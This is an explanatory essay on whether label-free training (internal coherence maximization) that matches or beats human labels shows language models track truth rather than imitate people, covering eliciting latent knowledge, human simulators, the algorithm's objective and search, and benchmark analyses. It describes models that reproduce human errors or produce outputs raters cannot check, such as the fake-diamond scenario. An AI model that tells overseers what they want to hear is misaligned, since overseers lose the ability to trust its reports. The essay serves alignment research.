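# Whether label-free training that beats human labels shows that language models track the truth rather than imitate people

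## What human simulation means and what a label-free result could show

Label-free elicitation, which research papers call unsupervised elicitation, means getting a language model to perform a task by training or prompting it on answers it produced itself. The result at issue comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). On two standard tests, the label-free model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers, and on a third it did better than one trained on human annotators' answers.

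A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a model trained on human judgements may learn to answer as people would, mistakes included, even where it has the knowledge to do better. Such a model is called a human simulator. The hope is that a model will instead track the truth, giving the answers its own knowledge indicates are true even where people would say otherwise. Whether better performance without human labels shows that a model tracks the truth depends on which people it might be imitating and where it got its knowledge.

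### How labels reach a model

Label-free elicitation starts from a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Wen and colleagues use "base model" strictly, excluding any model fine-tuned on demonstrations or trained with reinforcement learning. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

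To get a language model to do a particular task, developers usually supply labels, which are the answers that go with items. In one of the datasets that Wen and colleagues use, an item is a question plus a claim, for instance that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston, and the label is True or False. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on labelled items. Developers can also use in-context examples, which do not change the parameters. The user puts labelled items into the prompt, up to 160 in these experiments, and the model continues the pattern as it would with any other list.

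A gold label is the label a benchmark counts as correct, and its source varies widely. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues checked the final answers and had another language model compare the intermediate steps with the dataset's own. For Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two assistant replies is more helpful and harmless, they used the majority vote of four people as the gold label for each test item. Each Alpaca training item has one crowd label, which is a label from a single hired annotator.

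### Two ways to fit the same judgements

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that human supervision can go wrong in two ways. A model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and a model that learns to write what people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already given the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI system that runs the defences of a vault holding a diamond. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and pick plans that appear to end with the diamond on its pedestal. This fails when a plan ends with the diamond gone and a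 fake picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor must somehow represent the fake to predict the footage correctly, but people watching the footage can't tell that the picture is fake. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

An obvious remedy is to add a second component, a reporter, that can access the predictor's internal computations and answer questions in plain language. Human judges supply its training answers for scenes simple enough that they can be confident. Two different kinds of reporter fit those answers. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the scene into human terms, while a human simulator uses the footage to predict what a person watching it would conclude. Both give the same answers when the judges are right, so they have the same training error on those scenes. If a judge makes a mistake,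 training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator's correct answer is counted as an error.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, explains that a human simulator reasons through questions itself, much as people do, instead of reporting what the predictor has worked out. It therefore fails on questions that people cannot answer. The post corrects the common misreading that the simulator must want to please people.

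Better judges do not remove the ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned a break-in label the footage. That person knows which of, say, a hundred software flaws the plan exploited, while an onlooker might think of three others and notice nothing. A model that simulated this onlooker would fail in training. But a model that simulated a more patient onlooker, who checks all hundred flaws, would pass training and fail only later, on an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

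Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method with a single plausible failure. Experimenters use a less demanding standard. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong base models on labels from much weaker models. When the strong model outperformed its supervisor, they called this weak-to-strong generalization. It nearly always happened, though the strong model still performed much worse than the same model trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues describe their method as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor entirely.

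### From "no labels" to "truth"

The argument from their result to truth-tracking runs as follows.

1. The model learned its task without human labels.
2. It scored higher than a model that learned from human labels.
3. So it is not imitating humans.
4. So it tracks the truth.

Wen and colleagues themselves claim something more modest, that the method draws out capabilities the base model already has. Steps 1 and 2 are reports of experiments. The trouble is in step 3, because "human" changes its meaning on the way there. In the first two steps the humans are the annotators who labelled the data. In the third they are people in general. At least four hypotheses about the model are open at that point:

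- It imitates the individual annotator, slips and quirks included.
- It imitates the human consensus, which is what most people would say.
- It imitates a well-informed writer, and gives the answer that a careful reference work would give.
- It tracks the truth.

Removing the labels counts heavily against the annotator hypothesis, but not against the other three, because a model that never saw an annotator's answers has no reason to acquire that annotator's habits. In the vault example, the predictor learned from camera footage, and human opinion came in only through the reporter's training answers, so little of it would remain without them. A language model's base model learned from human writing, and predicting what people write includes predicting what they believe, so human opinion is present even without labels.

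Burns and colleagues list "pretraining leakage" among the limits of their weak-to-strong experiments. They note that the text a base model learns from already contains implicit human supervision, which may make human-level performance artificially easy to elicit. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the search for coherent answers as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

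A search for coherent labels might also select popular belief. Internal coherence maximization, the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, picks labels that the base model can readily infer from one another. Popular belief may meet that condition, because someone who accepts one piece of folk medicine probably accepts the next, and a model of such people can infer one label from another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may be more salient than truth, meaning that a model uses them more readily to explain a set of labels. The wording of the items also leaves open the possibility that the model is predicting a speaker's opinion, since each item ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by True or False, and those words introduce somebody's opinion in ordinary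 text.

The hypothesis that a model simulates a well-informed writer is the hardest of these to distinguish from truth-tracking, and some evidence supports it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models separate true from false by grouping the sources in their training text. Outlets such as the BBC and the New York Times share a style and agree on many facts, and a model can learn this cluster, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. To test this, they fine-tuned a chat model on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same benchmark rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions produced no such gain. The facts in the training questions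 didn't help answer the test questions, so fine-tuning had changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

Joshi and colleagues show the mechanism more plainly in a toy experiment. They trained small networks from scratch on equations from fictitious agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some agents were reliably truthful on every operator, the network applied the true meaning for a truthful agent even to an operator missing from that agent's training examples. When each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, the network extrapolated incorrectly even for the most truthful agent it was tested on, although its training data contained all the correct results.

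If this account is right, a model's grasp of truth is limited to roughly what the reliable writers in its training text knew. Joshi and colleagues accordingly do not expect the model to generalize to contexts where the training text contains no truthful statements. They define truthful text as text that agrees with what most domain experts accept, which nearly makes well-informed writers the standard of truth. They also say they do not know which features define the cluster, so the model may be relying on something as shallow as style.

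### Where the hypotheses come apart

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell these hypotheses apart. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 true-or-false questions with known answers, and the human consensus is right on 900 of them. The other 100 are disagreement cases, where the consensus is wrong. A model that imitates the consensus gets all of the 900 and none of the 100, so it scores 90%. A truth-tracking model with a random error rate of 10% gets 810 of the 900 and 90 of the 100, so it also scores 90%. On the disagreement cases alone, the imitating model scores 0% and the truth-tracking model scores 90%.

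The other two hypotheses fit the same example with two more invented assumptions. Suppose an individual annotator holds the consensus views but departs from them at random on one question in ten, through haste or misreading. Suppose also that the well-informed writer is right wherever the public is right and avoids 60 of the 100 popular errors.

| What the model does | Right on the 900 | Right on the 100 | Overall |
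|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates one annotator | 810 | 10 | 82% |
| Imitates the consensus | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Imitates a well-informed writer | 900 | 60 | 96% |
| Tracks the truth, with 10% random error | 810 | 90 | 90% |

The consensus simulator beats the annotator simulator by eight points even though it gets none of the disagreement cases right. Pooling many people's answers cancels their random errors but keeps the errors they share. A pure human simulator can therefore satisfy steps 1 and 2 of the argument, and beating human labels may only mean that a model is closer to the average person than a single annotator is.

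Let *d* be the share of disagreement cases, where the consensus answer is wrong, *b* the accuracy on those cases and *a* the accuracy on all other questions. Overall accuracy is then (1 − *d*)*a* + *db*. If *d* is 0.1, overall accuracy stays at 0.9 when *a* rises from 0.9 to 1 and *b* falls from 0.9 to 0. A truth-tracking model with random error rate *e* scores 1 − *e* and a consensus simulator scores 1 − *d*, so the truth-tracker scores higher only if it errs less often than people collectively do. Imitation can therefore score very well on a benchmark with few popular misconceptions.

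The problem is worse when the gold labels come from a vote. Scored against the consensus on the same 1,000 questions, the consensus simulator gets 100%, the annotator simulator 90% and the truth-tracker 82%. Half of the truth-tracker's answers that are marked wrong are in fact correct.

Looking only at cases where the judge is wrong is an old idea in this field. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only in the one where it is safe. Burns and colleagues did something comparable with real models in the weak-to-strong experiments. They measured how often the strong model agreed with its supervisor on items the supervisor got wrong, and found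 that larger models copied fewer of the errors. That is encouraging, but they caution that models may imitate people more readily, because a strong model may have no ready-made representation of how a small model errs, while future models will probably have a good one of how humans behave.

A commenter on the forum announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also places the decisive evidence in cases where a model knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else. The commenter describes the method as aimed at an average-case version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and says its practical promise depends on such cases.

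Which questions count as disagreement cases depends on the group being imitated, though. The 100 questions separate truth-tracking from imitation of the public, but the well-informed writer gets 60 of them right. Only the other 40 separate truth-tracking from imitation of that writer, who gets none of them right, while the truth-tracker gets about 36. Questions of this kind are hard to find. If experts have settled the answer, it is probably in the base model's training text, and a good imitation of an expert will produce it. If nobody knows the answer, there is no gold label to score against. The most useful test items are therefore ones that people tend to get wrong but that an experimenter can check without asking anyone's opinion, for example by doing a sum or looking up who wrote a document.

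## How internal coherence maximization chooses labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a label for each item in an unlabelled set. Developers then put the labelled items into a prompt as examples, or fine-tune the base model on them. The search scores labels only by how well they fit together, without checking them against correct answers. Whether the labels follow the truth, popular belief or something else therefore depends on what the score rewards and how people set up the task.

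### The objective

Wen and colleagues score a set of labelled items, D, with this formula:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, the program takes one item, shows the base model all the other items with their labels, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the item's current label. It does this for every item and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(label of item *i* | item *i*, all other items and their labels)

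The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so the best possible value is zero, which would mean the model could infer every label from the others with certainty. Wen and colleagues expect high values when all the labels reflect a single concept the model already has.

I(D) counts contradictions by summing an indicator, c, over pairs of items. Wen and colleagues describe c as checking whether two labels are consistent, which suggests that 1 means consistent, and one of their later algorithms does use it that way. But I(D) is a penalty, so in this formula c has to be 1 for an inconsistent pair and 0 for a consistent one. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so each contradiction adds 2 to I(D).

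The constant α sets how much weight predictability gets relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow. They judge the search's speed on the training data and use no validation set, so the correct answers don't influence their choice of α.

### A worked example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements about lying, honesty, hacking tests (getting a program past its automatic checks without doing the job properly) and writing correct code. Suppose that lying and honesty must get opposite labels, as must hacking tests and writing correct code. The probabilities in this table are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for all four labels within each labelling. α is 50.

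| Statements labelled true | Probability per label (invented) | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, correct code | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying, hacking tests | 0.8 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| Lying, correct code | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All four | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible labelling scores 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or −21.1. A labelling that approves of both lying and correct code also passes the consistency check, but it scores far worse on mutual predictability because no familiar attitude connects the two, so the labels are hard to infer from one another.

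The labelling that approves of lying and hacking tests is more troublesome because it is just as orderly as the sensible one, with every label reversed. If the labels were meaningless symbols such as X and Y, the two labellings would differ only in name and would get the same score. The sensible one scores higher only because the model has learned from its training text what people usually call true or good.

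"All true" gets the highest score. Identical labels are very easy to predict, and at 0.95 per label the predictability term is only −10.3. The two contradictions, each counted in both orders, subtract 4 points, for a total of −14.3. "All true" still wins if α is lowered to 20, scoring −8.1 against −8.4 for the sensible labelling. With these probabilities, the sensible labelling wins only if α is below about 18.5. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not change that threshold, because both terms grow in proportion. A penalty alone can therefore leave the search with a useless answer. Wen and colleagues found that, in practice, maximizing U(D) still left many contradictions in the labels, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

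The wording of a rule also matters. For comparisons between two responses, the published rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Taken literally, this allows both to be false, so labeling every claim false would produce no contradictions. To block both the all-true and all-false answers, the rule has to require opposite labels for the two claims, as the example does.

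### The search

Checking every possible labelling is impractical, because *n* true-or-false items have 2ⁿ of them. ICM instead uses a search method inspired by simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result early on to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search proceeds.

1. **Start.** The program picks about eight items at random, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions. With no examples at all, the model has too little context to understand the task and does little better than guessing. Labelling every item at the start, whether at random or with the model's unaided guesses, often traps the search in a bad position.
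2. **Sample an item.** The item may be new or already labelled, so the search can return to earlier mistakes. New items that share a consistency rule with a labelled item get a much higher chance of selection, for instance a hundred times higher.
3. **Label it.** The model sees the other labelled items, and the new item gets whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. **Repair contradictions.** If two labels now conflict, the program tries every consistent combination for that pair and picks the one with the highest score.
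5. **Accept or reject.** The program compares the repaired set with the old one. It always keeps an improvement, and it keeps a set that scores lower by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time.

The program repairs contradictions before it decides whether to accept a new label, and this order matters. In an illustration by Wen and colleagues, the labelled set already contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked true, and the search then draws "5 + 5 = 10" and proposes to mark it true as well. The two claims about 5 + 5 contradict each other, so the program compares a version that keeps the old label and marks the new claim false with a version that reverses the old label and marks the new claim true. The second version is correct and fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the program puts it forward. If the program had scored the new label before the repair,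 the contradiction would have counted against a correct label, and the older error might have survived simply because it was labelled first.

The published pseudocode accepts a repair only if it raises U(D), a condition missing from the prose description. Followed literally, this condition would sometimes prevent the program from removing contradictions. In the four-statement example, every fully consistent labelling scores below "all true", so the program would leave the contradictions in place unless a partly repaired set happened to score higher. The prose version avoids this problem because it takes the best consistent option.

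The temperature starts at 10 and at step *n* equals 10 / (1 + 0.99 log *n*), with a floor of 0.01. If the logarithm is natural, the temperature is about 1.8 after 100 steps and 1.1 after 2,560, the number of training items for TruthfulQA. The search never reaches the floor, because that would take more steps than any computer could run. The search therefore becomes stricter quickly at first and then slowly.

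These settings also explain why a high α slows the program down. Each new label adds the logarithm of its probability to P(D), which can only lower the total, so the score rises only if the new label makes the existing labels easier to predict by more than that amount, or if the accompanying repair removes enough contradictions. With α at 50, a reasonable label with a probability of 0.9 that leaves the other probabilities unchanged lowers the score by 5.3. The program would accept it 59% of the time at the first step but only 5% of the time at the hundredth. With α at 20, the score drops by 2.1, and the chance of acceptance at the hundredth step is 31%.

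### A version for larger datasets

The basic search takes a lot of computation. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that testing a single label means recomputing the probability of every label already in the set, with a separate run of the model for each. The number of runs therefore grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, took them hours on four high-end graphics processors. All the labelled items also have to fit into one prompt, which is difficult when items are long. A single item from the data used to train a commercial assistant can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

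Wen and colleagues therefore built a scalable variant that replaces in-context examples with fine-tuning. The base model first labels the whole dataset unaided. The program then splits the data at random into several folds, keeping items that share a consistency rule together. It relabels each fold using a copy of the model fine-tuned on all the other folds. It then merges the new labels, fine-tunes the main model on them and begins another round.

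A strict measure of mutual predictability would require a separate fine-tuned model for every item, trained on all the others. Folds approximate this with far less compute. With 5,000 items and five folds, for example, each copy trains on 4,000 labels and predicts the remaining 1,000, so relabelling takes five fine-tuning runs per round instead of 5,000. The program also simplifies how it resolves contradictions by finding the label in each group of linked items that the model is most confident about and changing the others to agree with it.

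The variant differs from the original algorithm in some ways that matter for the question of truth. It has no temperature and no test for accepting a new label, and it never computes U(D). It also starts from the model's unaided guesses on every item, one of the starting points from which the original search often got stuck. The variant is a form of bootstrapping, in which the model's own predictions become examples for the next round. Shrivastava and colleagues note that such methods can favour mutually predictable labels without explicitly optimizing for them, since each new label depends on the existing ones.

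The main model also changes from round to round. In the basic search, a fixed base model scores all the labels, but here the model that scores them has already been trained on an earlier version of them. As the pseudocode is written, the copies in the second round start from a main model trained on the labels of every fold, including the one they are about to relabel. A high probability may then partly reflect a memorized earlier label instead of an inference from the other labels. If the first round contains a systematic error, such as a preference for longer answers, later rounds could reinforce it. Wen and colleagues used this variant for their largest experiment, in which they trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

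### The human input that remains

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that ICM gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves, so it still needs human input such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles for a model to follow). They add in the paper that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the principles as intended.

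The most visible input is the wording of the task. An Alpaca item contains the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Without it, the model would have no basis for choosing which of the many differences between two responses the labels should track. One commenter on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, who had been replicating the project, thought that consistency and the "semantic anchors" in the prompts, words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", mattered much more than mutual predictability.

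Small differences in wording can change the question a model is answering. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to moral judgements, with each moral theory expressed as a claim. For utilitarianism, the prompt asks which of two statements is more useful, but the claim to be labelled is that one is "more pleasant" than the other, which is a different standard. The paper also compares claims that some group *has* a human right with claims that it *should have the right*, and every model made fewer errors on the second kind. The test counts denying somebody a right as an error. But "has the right" can also be a claim about current law, so a model that marks it false may be accurately describing some countries rather than rejecting the right as an ideal.

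Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in the public ICM code ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows, so after a bare space they tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had examples with random labels.

People also write the consistency rules. Some rules require very little knowledge of the task, such as knowing that A cannot be both better and worse than B, or noticing that two solutions to a school mathematics problem end in different numbers. The TruthfulQA rule contained much more information about the task. Wen and colleagues state it as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues report that the scheme actually used came from the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the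 same label if their gold labels matched, and different labels if they did not.

Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all appear as answers and all have the same gold label, so the search must mark all four true or all four false. The fact that London is the British capital can then be enough for a model to label all four correctly. Marking them all true may also lower mutual predictability, because the answers contradict each other in the prompt. For a question with eight answers, this rule reduces the possible labellings from 256 to two.

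The rule doesn't reveal which of the two is correct, so the model still has to determine that. A model that confidently labeled a popular misconception true could even end up labeling the other false answers true as well. But the labels on TruthfulQA still drew on outside information about the truth, and this benchmark is meant to test cases where popular belief and truth differ. A good result there is weaker evidence than it would be if someone could write the rule without knowing the answers.

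Human knowledge also enters, less visibly, through the choice of items. Comparison datasets contain each pair in both orders, so exactly half of the claims are true. In a test where the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote, each pair has one male and one female author, so whoever assembled the pairs had to know which post the man wrote. Shrivastava and colleagues call such conditions idealized, with roughly balanced training sets, an objective answer for every item, and no widespread feature more salient than the truth.

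Outside benchmarks, nobody can guarantee that the training examples are balanced between labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of training a model to identify malicious code. Most of the available code would be harmless, and a developer who wanted equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs would first have to know which were which. A balanced set therefore provides some information about the correct labels, though much less than the labels themselves.

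### A preference the method could not find

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and therefore prefers any poem that contains the word "sun". They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and used prompts and filters to ensure that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. They then ran ICM with Llama 70B, telling the model only to judge which poem was better. The gold labels always marked the sun poem as better, and ICM matched them no more often than random guessing would.

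Wen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of salience. The model has some idea of what makes a poem good, and the sun has no special place in it. The word "sun" was easy to detect, and labels based on it would have been consistent and, given enough examples, probably quite predictable. But coherence alone was not enough to lead the search to this concept, because nothing in the task description pointed to it and eight random labels were very unlikely to.

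This result fits the view that ICM draws out concepts the model already associates with the task, and it counts against the idea that ICM recovers the personal tastes of whoever made the gold labels. It is much weaker evidence about shared errors, because a model may readily associate a popular misconception with the word "true", whereas a liking for sun poems is one person's quirk and is not part of the model's idea of a good poem.

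The result also shows why U(D) cannot be used to detect that the search has missed its target. The search could have sorted the poems consistently by rhyme, length or conventional good taste and still had an accuracy near 50%, as long as these had no connection with the sun. U(D) might then have been high. Wen and colleagues could tell that the search had missed only because they had chosen the target themselves and could compare the labels with it.

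## Benchmark comparisons with gold and crowd labels

Wen and colleagues ran their main comparison on base versions of Llama 3.1, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. They had ICM label a training set, fine-tuned the base model on those labels, and measured how often the fine-tuned model agreed with the gold labels on separate test items. They repeated this with gold or crowd labels, and with labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model from OpenAI. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with the variation between runs.

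| Labels used in training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | – |
| One crowd label per item | – | – | 65.5 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-4o labels | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 |
| ICM labels | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 0.7 |
| *Training items* | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| *Test items* | 2,971 | 1,000 | 933 |

The claim that ICM matches gold labels comes from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the claim that it beats human labels comes from Alpaca. None of these benchmarks has results for both gold and crowd labels. Wen and colleagues made both comparisons on only one task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

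ICM's gains over the untrained model are large. Without examples, the base models scored 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA, even with a prompt that Anthropic optimized to make base models behave like assistants. ICM also did much better than contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method by Burns, Ye and colleagues that searches a model's activations for a direction that gives logically consistent answers. That method scored 67% on GSM8K, 53% on Alpaca and 63% on TruthfulQA, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across the model's layers.

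The differences between ICM and the other sources of labels are much smaller. ICM's 2.5-point advantage on Alpaca amounts to about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. The ± figures cover variation between training runs, but not variation from the choice of test comparisons. With another random sample of 933, a score near 68% would typically move by about 1.5 points. Some of that variation cancels out because both models were tested on the same comparisons, so the advantage may well be real, but Wen and colleagues' phrase "substantially outperforms" is too strong. ICM's 1.1-point deficits on GSM8K and TruthfulQA are likewise too small to show that gold labels are better.

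### Leaked labels and memorized answers

Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were "too good to be true" and suspected that they had trained on the real labels by accident. They reran the experiment on different datasets and on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One coauthor then reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

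These checks make a simple programming mistake unlikely, but they might not catch information that entered through the consistency rules, because a file without a label column can still record which answers must share a label. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency rules for TruthfulQA came from the gold labels.

Data contamination is a separate problem. A base model may have read a benchmark's questions and answers during its original training, in which case ICM might be drawing out memorized answers. Wen and colleagues had no access to the Llama training text and could not rule this out, but they offer four reasons to worry less:

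- The base models score close to chance when they get no examples.
- The classification format differs from the original format of GSM8K and TruthfulQA.
- Training with random rewards improves the benchmark scores of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba with serious contamination, but does not improve those of Llama.
- The data for their Claude assistant experiment was not in that model's training text.

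The first reason is weak, because elicitation is meant to draw out knowledge that a model does not show when asked directly, and that knowledge could include memorized answers. The last reason is sound but concerns a different experiment. The evidence about Qwen is more useful, though indirect.

The change of format reduces the risk of contamination more for GSM8K than for TruthfulQA. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues had language models write new solutions, so the base model is unlikely to have seen those solutions, even if it had seen the questions and final answers. TruthfulQA items use the benchmark's own answers, which had been public for years before Meta trained Llama 3.1. Contamination is therefore most plausible on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that matters most for whether models track the truth.

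If the base model had already memorized the benchmark's answers, the comparison with gold labels would still be fair, since both sets of labels went to the same base model. But a close match would be less impressive, because the model might need only a hint about the task to produce the answers. Memorization would also favour the hypothesis that the model imitates a well-informed writer, since it would be repeating what the benchmark's creators wrote.

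### GSM8K

In one GSM8K item, a solution concludes that if ten boxes hold 50 pencils in total, each holds five. A reader can verify that without relying on anyone's opinion, so GSM8K's gold labels are the most objective of the three sets. Some could still be wrong, for instance if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checked the intermediate steps, rejected a valid solution because its method was unfamiliar.

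The objectivity of GSM8K's answers does not help show whether the model tracks the truth or imitates people. Competent people who take their time over a school mathematics problem nearly always get the right answer, so the consensus and a well-informed writer would almost never disagree with the truth. Even a hasty annotator who misjudged 23 of every 100 solutions would match ICM's 77%, and there was no crowd-label baseline on GSM8K to compare with.

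The model's individual mistakes might be more informative than its total score. If it mostly accepted wrong solutions that look convincing to a person skimming them, and rejected those with an obvious slip, it would resemble a hurried human reader. Errors unrelated to how a solution looks to people would point away from imitation. The published accuracy shows that a base model can learn to recognize correct solutions from its own labels almost as well as from gold ones.

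### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* is far better suited to the question because it focuses on things people get wrong. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed them to catch what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. When they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass.

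Larger models were generally less truthful on the benchmark, and the largest model in one family scored 17% lower than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at reproducing what people write, including the mistakes. To check whether the odd wording of the questions was responsible, they changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions.

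ICM shows the opposite trend. Wen and colleagues found that it fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. If searching for coherent labels mainly brought out popular misconceptions, the larger model should have been more vulnerable, because larger models learn those misconceptions better. This is evidence against ICM imitating popular opinion, but it is weaker because the consistency rule used the gold labels.

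The score of 90.9% supports the same conclusion, but how strongly depends on how often the popular answer is wrong, which nobody has measured. If it were wrong on 9.1% of the items, a perfect consensus simulator would also score 90.9%. The questions had to be ones that "some humans would answer falsely", which is a much weaker condition than most people getting them wrong. One of GPT-3's false answers was that the US government caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, a conspiracy theory that most people don't believe. Some items also pair a question with a false answer that few people would find tempting.

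The only human score in the original study comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues judged 94% of those answers true. This score is weak evidence of what the public believes without looking anything up. Most people would probably get more than 9% of the items wrong, because many of these myths are widespread, but a survey of unaided people on the same items would be much better evidence.

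TruthfulQA does little to distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that imitates a well-informed writer. Lin and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves, gave each question a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page, and describe their standard of truth as similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. A model that reliably reproduces what a good encyclopedia would say therefore gets nearly everything right by that standard, without tracking the truth in any further sense. The benchmark tests for popular errors but for hardly any errors in reference works, because its answers are based on such sources.

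Lin and colleagues also had an outside researcher choose between one true and one false answer for 100 questions. The researcher disagreed with them on 7%, though they suspected that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. The tasks differ, but this suggests that an informed person would agree with the gold labels a little over 90% of the time, about as often as both the ICM model and the gold-label model did.

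Using TruthfulQA for training raises another problem. Lin and colleagues intended it only for models that had seen none of its questions, in training or in the prompt, and suspected that showing examples would make a model look more truthful than it is in practice. The questions all have a tempting wrong answer, so a model that sees enough of them could learn to reject whichever claim sounds more striking. ICM might well find that rule, since it makes the labels easy to predict from one another. A model that followed the rule would score well on TruthfulQA but would also reject surprising claims that are true.

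The fine-tuning experiment by Joshi, Rando and colleagues does not settle whether language models track the truth or imitate people, because their model may have adopted a truthful persona or merely learned to reject claims that sound like folklore. A better test would mix popular myths with facts that sound like myths.

The GPT-4o labels led to a score of 81.9%, nine points below ICM, even though, as Wen and colleagues point out, GPT-4o is larger than the Llama models and had received a great deal of human supervision. Training on human feedback might have made GPT-4o more inclined to repeat what people believe, but the gap could also come from the extra information ICM had. GPT-4o labelled each item separately, choosing the majority of ten sampled answers, while ICM could compare answers to the same question and use a rule for which ones belonged together.

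### Alpaca and the arithmetic of noise

Alpaca is the only one of the three benchmarks on which ICM was compared directly with human labels, and its gold labels are the least like facts. Each test item's gold label comes from a vote of four people, while the human baseline was trained on single judgements.

The comparisons appear to come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), since the original Alpaca dataset had only one response per instruction. Dubois and colleagues had one small model write two responses to each of 10,000 Alpaca instructions, and people chose the better one. Many of the pairs were probably close in quality because both responses came from the same model. People often disagreed about them, and an individual annotator sided with the majority of three others only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

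Disagreement of this kind gives an advantage to any model that predicts the typical person. Suppose that on each comparison there is an answer most people would give, and that each annotator independently gives it 70% of the time. The majority of three annotators then matches it with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A majority vote of three annotators therefore matches the prevailing opinion 78.4% of the time. A fourth annotator makes ties possible. The figure stays at 78.4% if a coin toss settles them, but rises to 88.6% of the remaining items if the experimenter discards them.

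Suppose a perfect consensus simulator and an ordinary annotator both take the test, and the gold label is the majority vote of three other people. The simulator always gives the prevailing answer, so it scores 78.4%. The annotator agrees with the gold label when both match prevailing opinion or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216, or 61.4%. The simulator scores 17 points higher whether or not the prevailing answers are true.

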